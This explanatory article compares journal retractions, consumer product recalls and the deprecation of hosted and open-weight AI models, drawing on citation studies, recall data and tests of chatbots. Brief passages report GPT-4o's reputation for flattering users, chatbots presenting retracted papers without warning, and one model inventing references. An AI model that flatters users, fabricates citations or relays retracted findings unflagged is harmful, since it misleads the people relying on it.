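# What retracted papers and recalled products teach about deprecating released AI models

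## What does it mean to withdraw something already released?

Withdrawal is any attempt to end the use of something already released. Journals withdraw papers whose results prove unreliable, manufacturers withdraw cots and cars, and AI companies now withdraw models several times a year. What remains afterwards varies. Anyone can still read a retracted paper. A recalled cot stays in the bedroom until a parent acts on the recall. A hosted AI model becomes unavailable on the day its provider shuts it down, while a model that people have downloaded keeps running on their machines.

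How a withdrawal works depends largely on who has the item being withdrawn. A manufacturer recalling a product must get strangers to act, because they now have it. The provider of a hosted model never handed the model over, so it can withdraw it without users having to do anything.

### Retraction, recall and market withdrawal

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, describes it as "a mechanism for correcting the literature and alerting readers". Because the purpose is to correct the record rather than to punish, honest error is as good a reason to retract as fraud. If the evidence is still inconclusive, an editor can publish a weaker notice, called an expression of concern. COPE revised its guidelines in 2025, and the grounds for retraction now include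 unverifiable authorship and undisclosed involvement of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The retracted paper usually stays online. For example, under the journal JARCS's policy, *Corrections and Retraction*, the original article remains on the website, typically with a "Retracted" watermark and a link to the note explaining the decision.

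In everyday use, a recall is an action to retrieve, repair, replace or disable products that users already have, but official usage is inconsistent. For *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed 510 reports and papers and interviewed 25 practitioners. They defined a recall broadly as any action, voluntary or legally required, that an organisation takes to keep people from using consumer goods that have a safety defect or break regulations. Regulators differ on how far down the supply chain a recall must reach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes by hazard, and generally only the most serious class extends to consumers. The other two may stop at the shop or the wholesaler.

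Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a recall is meant to get a product back from consumers, while a "market withdrawal" is meant to keep a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The FDA uses the same term for something that its definition of a recall expressly excludes, so readers who move between American and European documents need to check which meaning applies.

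A product can be recalled without being sent back. Tesla fixed a defect in its Autopilot driving software over the internet without telling the US road safety regulator or the owners. The regulator replied in 2021 that the law required the company to notify it and start a recall. Elon Musk has called the word "anachronistic" for such cases. Astvansh and colleagues agree with the regulator that an update counts as a recall if it fixes a safety defect or a breach of the rules. They also report the view of a staff member at the US consumer product regulator that a service, by its nature, cannot be recalled. A hosted AI model is much closer to a service than to a physical product, which is one reason the AI industry has its own terms for withdrawal.

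### Hosted models, open weights and the names of models

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. People can use those numbers in two ways.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers. A program that uses the model, such as a customer service tool, sends a request containing the model's name and some text to an endpoint, an internet address that accepts such requests. The provider's computers run the model on the text and send back the result. The rules for these exchanges make up the provider's application programming interface, or API. The program's developer never has a copy of the model and can use it only while the provider keeps answering requests.

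The publisher of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the file can copy it, pass it on, and run it without asking anybody. Deleting the download page doesn't affect existing copies.

A request can name a model in two ways. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. A developer who chose the alias leaves the old model without doing anything, while one who chose the snapshot stays on it until it closes. The form of a name doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the company's 4.6 generation, a name without a date,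 such as claude-sonnet-4-6, is a fixed snapshot, although for some earlier models the undated name was an alias.

A shutdown notice can confuse readers if it doesn't make clear which model names it covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had received a shutdown notice for the dated GPT-5 mini snapshot asked whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would keep working. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated name. By November, OpenAI listed both names with the same shutdown date.

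Even a fixed snapshot's behaviour can change somewhat. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for a given model name, but it may change the software around them, including the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests or answers). A provider can therefore sometimes repair a hosted model without withdrawing it, much as Tesla repaired its cars.

### Deprecation and shutdown

Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will shut down a model or endpoint. The model normally works as before until the shutdown date, when it stops accepting requests. Google's *Gemini deprecations* and OpenAI's page make the same distinction, while Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls a model "retired" after shutdown. On Anthropic's own API, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error.

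Programmers used the term "deprecation" long before language models existed, and its older meaning is milder. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) explains the difference. When maintainers deprecate a function in a code library, it usually keeps working for at least one more release. Programmers who dislike the change can also keep the old version, which developers who depend on a hosted model cannot do.

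A model's shutdown date does not always end access to it, however. Cloud companies that resell a model may set their own dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platform on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud gave its existing customers until August 23, according to *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. OpenAI lets some developers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A shutdown can also go unnoticed. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026, it routed requests for that model to its successor, so an application whose developer had missed the news kept running on a different model.

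### Three tasks in every withdrawal

Anyone who wants to end the use of something already released has to stop new supply, inform those who already have it, and end existing use. They can do one of these well and fail at the others. A regulator that revokes a medicine's licence stops pharmacies from dispensing it, but doesn't remove the tablets people already have at home.

| Kind of withdrawal | Stops new supply? | Informs those who hold it? | Ends existing use? |
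|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction of a paper | Usually not; the paper stays readable | Yes, by a notice attached to the paper | Leaves this to readers |
| Market withdrawal (EU sense) | Yes | Not its aim; the goods are still in the supply chain | No |
| Recall from consumers | Yes | Yes, by public announcement or direct notice | Tries to, usually with the owner's help |
| Deprecation of a hosted model | Sometimes, if the provider turns away new customers | Yes, by email and on a web page | Not yet |
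| Shutdown of a hosted model | Yes | Failed requests alert those who missed the notice | Yes, on that provider's platform |
| Removal of open weights from a download page | Yes, from that page | Not by itself | No |

Direct notice is a message sent to an identified owner or user, rather than an announcement they might miss. It suits hosted models well because the provider has a record of which accounts use which model. A cot manufacturer seldom knows who has its cots, and a journal does not know who has read a paper.

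Providers sometimes carry out only the first task, ending supply to new users while existing use continues. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. It said the models were not deprecated and would stay in service until further notice.

People most often treat the second and third tasks as one. A parent may read the recall notice for a cot and keep using it. A developer may not know that a model is about to shut down, yet stop using it that day because it no longer responds. Awareness and use therefore need to be measured separately, but most of the common statistics measure only one of them or mix the two.

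### How each field measures success

For papers, the usual measure is the number of post-retraction citations, which are citations made after the cited paper was retracted. These are easy to count but somewhat hard to interpret, because a citing article may have been finished before the retraction notice appeared, or may cite the retracted paper to criticise it.

There is also a more basic problem. Most papers attract fewer citations as they age, with or without a retraction. Suppose a paper drew 20 citations in the year before its retraction and 8 in the year after, a fall of 12. Suppose also that a similar paper, which nobody retracted, went from 20 to 12 over the same period. (The figures are invented.) The effect of the retraction is then the difference between the two changes:

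(8 − 20) − (12 − 20) = −4

Ageing accounts for eight of the twelve lost citations, and the retraction for four. The paper would have received 12 citations without the retraction, so the retraction reduced its citations by a third, rather than the 60 percent that a simple before-and-after count suggests. This estimate depends on the comparison paper being a good match, especially in how fast its citations were already falling.

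For consumer products, the standard measure is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that companies report as refunded, replaced, repaired or destroyed. Discarded products bias this rate downward. Owners who threw a cot away years before the recall will never report it, so it counts as uncorrected although no child sleeps in it. A low correction rate can therefore mean that very little danger remains or that a great deal does. To tell which, one needs an estimate of how many units were still in use when the recall began, for instance from similar products of the same age that nobody recalled. The rate also depends on whether it includes unsold stock, which a company can recover far more easily than units in people's homes.

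For hosted models, the best available measure is late migration, which is when developers change the model in an application's code only after the old model's shutdown date. Kim counted these changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and its history, by searching for edits whose descriptions named a retired model and comparing their dates with the providers' official shutdown dates. Late migration differs in kind from the other two measures, because no late migrator was still using the old model on the provider's standard service, which had closed. It mostly measures whether people learned of the shutdown and acted in time.

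A count of late migrations also needs a comparison, because developers leave old models all the time for newer or cheaper ones. Only the rate at which they leave similar models with no shutdown date would show how much a shutdown adds. Some of the applications in Kim's data had probably fallen out of use before the shutdown, and their owners tidied up the code later. Two people who checked a sample classed only 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to working software. Projects that nobody ever updated hardly appear in the data. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows most clearly why the comparison is needed. Google shut it down on June 1, 2026, and Kim found that developers moved away from it at a nearly constant 23 to 29 changes a week from February through July. Every change after June 1 counts as late, but the steady rate gives no sign that the shutdown prompted any of them.

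### Routine retirement and withdrawal because of a hazard

Companies also stop supplying products for ordinary commercial reasons. A furniture maker that discontinues a cot because it no longer sells doesn't object to parents keeping theirs. But if the maker recalls the cot because its slats trap infants' heads, the recall has failed for every cot still in use.

AI shutdowns so far have mostly resembled the discontinued cot. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI said it was shutting down a large group of models to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier for developers, and described one set of them as having "declining usage". Exceptions include Galactica, a language model for scientists, which Meta took offline in November 2022, three days after its launch, when users showed that it produced convincing false science.

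The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT falls somewhere in between. OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. It removed the model again in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports OpenAI's stated reason, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. The model also had a reputation for flattering people, and some users had grown attached to it. Low use is a routine reason to retire a model, while an excessively agreeable chatbot is arguably a hazard. But OpenAI probably did not consider GPT-4o seriously dangerous, since it left the model available to developers through its API, where the last dated versions are scheduled to close in January 2027.

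Most AI shutdowns are routine, which limits what they can teach about withdrawing dangerous models. If a provider picks models that people are already abandoning, use will fall after the announcement whatever the announcement contains. Providers also give generous notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though it reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Such notice is a courtesy when a model is merely old, but if a model helped people break into computer systems, six months of normal service would mean six more months of harm, and selling dedicated capacity after the shutdown date would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it.

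What users turn to after a withdrawal probably also depends on why the model was withdrawn. In a routine retirement, the provider recommends a newer model, and most customers have little reason to refuse it because they wanted a working application rather than that particular model. If a model is withdrawn as hazardous, someone who valued it for the hazardous capability has good reason to look for another model that has it. They may find one among the open-weight models, which no provider can switch off.

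## Do retracted papers stop being cited?

Authors keep citing papers after journals retract them, and they seldom mention the retraction. It is harder to tell whether retraction reduces citations, and researchers who used comparison groups have reached opposite conclusions. Other researchers have emailed authors about the retractions, with disappointing results.

### What authors write when they cite a retracted paper

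Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences and table cells that cite the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if the citing article appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most authors some time to see the notice before publishing. They found 13,252 passages with post-retraction citations.

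Next they looked for acknowledgments of the retraction by searching the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", and by checking whether the citing paper also cited the retraction notice. They read every hit, because "withdrawal" in a biomedical article may well refer to drugs. Only 722 passages, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction.

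Even authors who knew a paper had been retracted did not always reject it. Of the 722 passages, 453 cited the retracted paper as related work, and one of these added that further evidence had since supported the finding. Another 62 used the paper as an example of problematic science, 35 explained why it had been left out of a review, and 20 still used something from it.

Citations are much more likely to mention a retraction when it is famous. Hsiao and Schneider collected earlier counts, including one for Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. From 2011 to 2018, 72 percent of citations to Wakefield's paper mentioned the retraction. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 47.5 percent.

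The 5.4 percent figure is at best a rough guide to how many authors know of a retraction, because an author may know of it and not mention it. It also doesn't measure whether citations fell. 5.4 percent of the remaining citations could acknowledge a retraction whether it eliminated nine tenths of a paper's citations or none.

Hsiao and Schneider tracked citations over time, but their method cannot show how much citations declined. They called a paper active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. Between 2013 and 2020, the active share of retracted papers fell from 80 to 25 percent, but the share of non-retracted papers also fell, from 60 to 26 percent. Both declines are partly due to the data ending in August 2020, because a paper next cited in 2021 would count as inactive. They also chose comparison papers with the same citation counts as the retracted ones. If those counts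 include citations made after the retraction, the matching hides some of the effect of retraction.

### Two controlled studies, two answers

*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared retracted papers with matched ones and reported an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline in future citations". According to the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the study covered 677 biomedical retractions from 1972 to 2006 and used the papers published just before and after each retracted one as controls. The blog reports that annual citations fell by 65 percent overall relative to the controls. The drop was 50 percent in the first year and had reached 72 percent by the tenth.

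Neale and colleagues had earlier studied almost the same set of retracted papers and found no significant decline in citations. Furman explained the difference in a comment on the blog. Neale's team compared how many citations retracted papers and their neighbours received after the retractions, while his own team compared how much each group's citation rate had changed. Retracted papers start out with more citations than their neighbours, so the two methods can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, a paper drops from 30 citations a year to 10 after its retraction, while a neighbouring paper gets 10 a year throughout. Comparing only the citations after the retraction would show no difference, even though the retracted paper lost two thirds of its citations.

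Comparing changes is the better way to isolate the effect of a retraction, but it has a weakness here because, as Furman and colleagues also found, retractions arise most often among highly cited papers. When a paper's citations are at their peak, they will probably fall more than its neighbours' even without a retraction, so some of the 65 percent drop may be due to fading attention. But attention would have to fade very quickly to explain a halving within one year.

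By contrast, a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell and two colleagues found little evidence that any type of notice, including retraction, had a meaningful effect on citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. The team followed citations to 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, issued expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41. The remaining 70 carried no notice and served as the comparison. Citations to papers with and without notices rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates.

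The difference may have several causes. With only 23 retractions, a moderate decline could easily go undetected. The other 79 notices were weaker than retractions, and some were nearly invisible. The preprint's team wrote in a comment under the article that two publishers had posted many of their editors' notes only on the articles' web pages, where indexing services did not pick them up. For those papers, the result may mean only that hardly anyone saw the note.

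The comparison papers were not sound either. The preprint team had reported all 172 papers to the journals in 2019 over suspected misconduct and irregular data. If readers had heard about the case and begun to avoid all of this researcher's work, citations to both groups would have fallen together and the comparison would not have shown the drop. This is possible, but there is little sign of it in the citation curves, which rise and slowly decline in both groups as expected for papers nobody had questioned. A second comparison group, of similar trials by other researchers, would help show whether this happened.

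Timing is probably the most important difference. The notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were already at or near their peak, whereas half the retractions in Furman's sample came within two years. The preprint team also favours this explanation, and told Retraction Watch that the trials were probably embedded in the literature and in databases by the time a notice appeared. Later researchers may well have found the trials through the reference lists of other articles and never visited the page that carried the notice.

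Other research suggests prominence matters too. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of 304 papers retracted between 2014 and 2016, in which citations fell only for papers from the most-cited quarter of journals. They also describe a study of 387 retracted clinical trials, in which citations fell furthest for trials included in mass retractions that the media covered widely. Furman's sample also leaned towards prominent work, with many papers from top US universities.

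The studies suggest that retracting a well-known paper early reduces its citations considerably, while retracting an obscure one late may have almost no effect. Jodi Schneider, whose study reported the 5.4 percent figure, doubts that the findings on one researcher's trials apply generally. Studd and colleagues reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Furman's 65 percent figure may not apply generally either, because it covers retractions only up to 2006, before the recent flood of papers from paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fake research.

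### Telling authors directly

If authors cite retracted papers because they never see the notice, telling them should help. Researchers who cited a paper before its retraction normally learn of the retraction only by chance, according to the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* website. The program RetractoBot emails authors when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. Its creators at the University of Oxford tested it in a large randomised trial.

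*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports the results of a randomised trial covering 15,921 retracted papers, all in PubMed and published since 2000. For 7,958 of them, the program emailed authors who had cited the paper and whose contact details were public, sending 246,749 deliverable emails in January and early February 2024. It sent nothing for the other 7,963. The team then waited three months, so that articles already in press could appear, and counted new citations to the retracted papers from May 2024 to May 2025.

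Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question, 80.6 percent had not known about any of the retractions listed in their email. About 6 percent of the emails got an answer, and people who already knew may have been less likely to respond, so the share among all recipients could be lower. Most of the longer written feedback was positive.

The trial gave many authors information they had lacked, but it had no significant effect on how often the retracted papers were cited. The difference in the mean citation rate between the two groups was −0.007, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041. The result held in all the team's other planned analyses.

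One reason may be that the emails went only to people who had already cited a retracted paper, while the outcome counted citations by anyone. Suppose past citers account for a tenth of new citations, and an email persuades half of those who would have cited the paper again not to do so (these figures are also invented). Total citations then fall by only 5 percent. Newcomers to the subject, who perhaps needed the warning most, received no email.

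RetractoBot may also have had few citations left to prevent. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53 percent had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, and one paper had 637 of the 2,210 total. If RetractoBot's papers were similar, most would have received almost no further citations anyway, and the few that received many would have made any average hard to estimate.

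The three-month wait was probably too short to exclude every article written before the emails arrived. *Why Retractions Don’t Reach the Papers That Cite Them*, a post by Enago, a company that sells services to academic authors, cites a systematic review of biomedical journals in which median times from submission to publication ranged from 70 to 558 days. Some citations counted in the summer of 2024 must therefore have come from manuscripts submitted before the first email. DeVito and colleagues plan to look again after a longer follow-up.

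They also suggest that reference-management software, which increasingly warns users about retracted papers, may already have had an effect. Such warnings would reach authors citing papers in either group and shrink the difference between the groups. But four in five respondents didn't know about the retractions, which would be odd if the warnings had reached most authors. RetractoBot's emails could also have affected the control group, because an author emailed about one paper may have checked the rest of their references, including papers in that group.

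A smaller trial avoids the problem of emailing one set of people and counting citations by another. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues wrote to people about their own publications and checked whether they corrected them. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a stated method, and a clinical guideline recommends treatments based partly on such reviews. The team found 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited as evidence one or more of 27 retracted trials by a single research group, without acknowledging the retraction. The team judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45 of these publications, in most cases substantially.

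Two of the 88 publications had corrections before the team sent any emails. For the other 86, the team randomly varied whether it emailed only the contact author or up to three authors, and whether it included the journal's editor. It received replies for 62 percent of publications when it emailed up to three authors and 40 percent when it emailed only the contact author. Including the editor did not affect the reply rate, and neither change increased the number of corrections. A year after the emails, only 9 publications had been corrected.

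The researchers sent some kind of email about every publication in this trial, so it cannot show how many would have been corrected anyway. Still, few were corrected, even though the recipients had been told which trials were unreliable and emails about roughly half of the publications got a reply. One reason may be that correcting a review can require redoing its analysis and persuading a journal to publish the change. Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark affected publications until their authors have resolved the problem, to warn readers in the meantime.

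Notifying authors while they can still edit their text may be more effective. *FLoRA-Notify*, the protocol for another randomised trial, proposes notifying preprint authors, who can normally still revise their papers, about replications of the studies they cite. It does not cover retractions.

### How the retraction gets separated from the paper

A journal attaches its retraction notice to its own copy of the paper, but readers often use another copy. Many researchers keep PDFs and have little reason to return to the journal's website. In the comments on his Scholarly Kitchen article about Furman's study, Phil Davis reported finding retracted papers on faculty pages, in library repositories and on commercial sites promoting supplements and surgery. Copies of withdrawn machine-learning datasets pose much the same problem. A service called CrossMark puts a logo on papers that links to their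 current status, even from a saved PDF, but readers must click it to see that status.

Whether readers learn that a paper was retracted can depend on where they look it up. Hsiao and Schneider cite a check of 150 retracted papers. Publishers had labelled the PDFs of 132, and about three quarters of the papers had a link to the retraction notice. PubMed labelled all 150, while CINAHL, a nursing database on the EBSCO platform, labelled none.

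Schneider, Lee, Zheng and Salami compared retraction data from Retraction Watch, Scopus, Web of Science and Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications. Enago reports that they found 49,924 publications that at least one source flagged as retracted, but all four flagged only 3 percent of these. Some of the disagreement may arise because a database cannot flag a paper it does not cover. Even so, anyone who checks only one source risks missing retractions that another has recorded.

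A retraction label can also disappear when someone moves references from one program to another. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch described testing this with 47 papers that one journal had retracted in 2025. The articles' web pages, PDFs and individually downloaded references were all clearly labelled as retracted. When the reader exported all 47 references from Web of Science in bulk, the words "Retracted Article" appeared only in the field for the article's type, and EndNote, a widely used reference manager, showed no alert. This is one person's test of one set of papers, but it shows how an author could import a correctly labelled retracted paper without being warned.

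To catch retracted papers that users may have saved years earlier, reference managers can compare a user's library with a list of retractions and display a warning when they find a match. The retraction data are easy to get, since Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023, updates it every working day and lets anyone query it for free. The warnings can't help authors who don't use such software, and they can fail if a reference lacks the information needed for a match.

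NISO, a US organisation that sets information standards, addresses the earlier steps in its guidance on the Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC). It asks publishers to label retracted items consistently and to pass the information on to the databases that list them, so that the label appears there too. Studd and colleagues, who describe the transfer of such data to indexing services as "problematic", hope the guidance will help. But better labelling alone would not have produced earlier notices in their 172 trials.

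Some citations appear after a retraction only because publishing is slow. In an example from Enago, a journal retracted a paper on hydrogen production on June 23, 2025, and another article cited it two days later. Of 151 papers retracted that month for serious faults and cited at least once, 46 gained new citations after the retraction, a median of 148 days later. An author whose article appeared 148 days after a retraction had probably submitted it beforehand.

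Even so, the authors may have had time to remove the citation. In one study of health education journals, peer review and revision took an average of 181 days and production another 83, so a retraction 148 days before publication would often have come while authors could still change their manuscript. Enago's author suggests that journals check reference lists automatically at submission, at revision and just before acceptance. Unlike RetractoBot's emails, these checks would also catch authors citing a retracted paper for the first time, but Enago's author reports no trial of them.

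News of a retraction also spreads through unofficial channels, such as colleagues, blogs and the press. *Too official to be effective* (Xu, Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined one such channel and the continued use of retracted articles. Its title suggests little confidence in formal notices. Citations fall more after widely reported retractions, which fits that view, although the papers that attract reporters probably differ from other retracted papers in many ways. A librarian commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen thought that researchers trust word from their colleagues more than they trust a database or publisher. RetractoBot's emails were also unofficial, since they came from a university institute and not from the journals, but that was evidently not enough to make them work.

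### Reviews and guidelines that rely on retracted trials

Citation counts weight all citations equally, but a retracted paper does more harm when its numbers are used in a medical calculation than when an introduction mentions it in passing. A meta-analysis, for example, pools the results of several trials into one estimate of a treatment's effect, so a fabricated trial can change the estimate even if readers of the meta-analysis never hear of that trial.

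The VITALITY study, published by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, began with 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from them in a meta-analysis. (This is a different Xu from the author of the study on unofficial channels.) The team first recalculated 4,095 meta-analyses from their reported data and reproduced the published result for 3,902. They then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculation.

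| What changed when the retracted trials were removed | Estimated share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Most meta-analyses thus kept both their direction and their significance. Typically only one of the pooled trials was retracted, making up about a sixth of the total. Meta-analyses of few trials were more likely to change, and in 205 of the 4,095 every trial had been retracted. Results about a treatment's harms changed direction more often than results about its benefits (11.6 percent against 8.0 percent). Xu and colleagues point out that harms are rarer and fewer trials report them, so there is less evidence from sound trials to outweigh a bad one.

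An earlier study by Fanelli and colleagues, which Avenell's team cites, found that retracted papers had little influence on the results of 50 meta-analyses, though the researchers expected the effect to vary with the case. Avenell's team judged that half of the reviews and guidelines they examined would probably change if the retracted trials were removed. But those trials came from a single group, and several might enter the same review. The team also relied on researchers' judgement, whereas Xu and colleagues could recalculate the results. The VITALITY figures are therefore the better guide to a typical meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial.

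Removing retracted trials from a review can change its conclusion. A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials and found a relative risk of nausea of 1.36 with droperidol compared with granisetron, which favoured granisetron. After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three of the 19 remained. The relative risk fell to 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.33, so the drugs no longer clearly differed.

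Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38 percent) came out after the journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. A check for retractions could in principle have caught these, although a few of the reviews were presumably already in press. The other 62 percent came out before any retraction, so they need correcting afterwards. Corrections seldom followed Avenell's emails, and Xu and colleagues found that most of the reviews had not been corrected.

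They then found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews in which removing retracted trials substantially changed a result. These guidelines did not necessarily give wrong advice. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery, for instance, cited the 2006 review but did not use its comparison of droperidol and granisetron. It did, however, describe the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established", based on what it called valid meta-analyses. One of the 2006 review's safety results, on dizziness with droperidol, came from eight trials that have all since been retracted. The study did not measure whether any patient received worse treatment as a result.

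### Chatbots that answer from retracted papers

People now also come across retracted research through AI chatbots, which may summarise a paper without showing the page that carries the retraction notice. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tried nine free tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted in the Retraction Watch database. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

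ChatGPT 5 did best, but it answered all five questions correctly for only eight of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. In the first two questions, where a user would have no reason to suspect a problem, the tools presented between 2 (Microsoft Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the 15 papers without a warning.

Requiring five correct answers is strict, because a tool that identifies the retraction still fails if it gives one poor summary. But ten of the papers were among the most famous retractions, and the tools would probably do worse on obscure ones. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The overview questions matter more for the spread of retracted findings, because someone who asks whether a paper has been retracted is already wary of it.

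In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) used more papers but a narrower test. They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that …?" ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and pointed out the retraction in about half of the 93 answers. Naming the retracted paper was reasonable, since the questions practically asked for it, but failing to mention the retraction was a mistake. DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its answers.

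Chatbots without web access are bad at identifying retracted papers, even when asked directly. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers, all retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described 82 to 88 percent of them as not retracted. They rarely made the opposite error. When given the full text of articles that had not been retracted, they falsely claimed a retraction 55 times and answered correctly nearly 49,000 times.

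In another test, Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including retracted and sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5 percent of papers by other authors named Boldt. The chatbots may have relied more on the author's reputation than on the status of each paper.

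Newer versions have replaced many of these models, and a tool that searches the web can check a paper's status if its developers make it. However, in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in April 2017, and did not mention the retraction. The same happened when they asked about an immune-system protein. These two examples were chosen to make a point, so they show that the error still occurs, but not how often.

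Training data is one likely source of the problem. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of these, 79 percent had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained on peS2o would therefore be trained on the retracted findings, in most cases without any sign that something was wrong with them.

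Gracia also tested whether labels help models identify the correct version of a text, using corrections to EU laws in place of retractions. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, they picked the corrected version 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models answered correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. The labels were part of the question, so the test does not show whether adding them to training data would work as well.

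## How many recalled consumer products are returned, repaired or thrown away?

The owner of a recalled cot has to hear of the recall, check whether it covers their model, and then send something back or fit a new part, whereas an author can stop citing a retracted paper by deleting a line. In the largest official American count, companies corrected only about 6 percent of the recalled products that consumers already had. The rate was about 50 percent when the company could contact nearly every buyer. Nobody has good figures for how many products owners threw away.

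### How a US recall works

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods in the United States, while other agencies handle cars, food and medicines. The CPSC seldom orders a recall, because it must first hold a hearing and the company can then go to federal court. According to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the CPSC had brought only six cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. Most took over a year and one took almost seven years, and a product normally stays on the market in the meantime. The CPSC therefore negotiates nearly all recalls, which gives companies a say in the terms.

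CPSC staff described the usual steps in a recall at a public meeting (*Recall Effectiveness Workshop* transcript, 2017). The company first submits a corrective action plan, which describes the hazard, how the company will tell people about it and what it will offer them. It then stops selling the product and alerts distributors and shops. CPSC asks shops to block sales of the item at the till and online, and to set aside their remaining stock.

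Next, the company contacts the buyers it can identify, issues a public notice jointly with the CPSC, and offers owners a refund, a replacement or a repair. The CPSC wants this to cost owners nothing, because even a postage charge discourages people from taking part.

The company then files monthly progress reports on how many units it has corrected and how many people it has notified. CPSC staff also visit shops and contact some consumers to check that the recall is happening. They use the monthly reports to decide when to close the case.

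This supervision used to be patchy. GAO found that a quarter of companies had filed fewer than half of their monthly reports. CPSC staff made 20 checks on a recall of 1,807 products with two reported injuries, but none on a recall of 86,752 products with 11 reported injuries. CPSC has since issued guidance on how many checks to make and begun tracking overdue reports, according to GAO's later updates.

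If a company refuses to recall a product, the CPSC can publish a warning. *Safe at Home in 2025?* (Murray, 2025) counted 63 such warnings in 2024, more than in the previous nine years combined. All but four were about products sold only online. A warning may tell owners about the danger, but it doesn't get them a refund or a repair.

### What the 65 percent correction rate includes

At the 2017 meeting, Carol Cave of the CPSC's compliance office presented an analysis of 865 closed product-defect cases, which had an overall correction rate of about 65 percent. Cave said the cases came from fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The official summary, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), gives 2014 to 2016, but Cave mentioned a 2013 recall in the data, so her dates are probably right.

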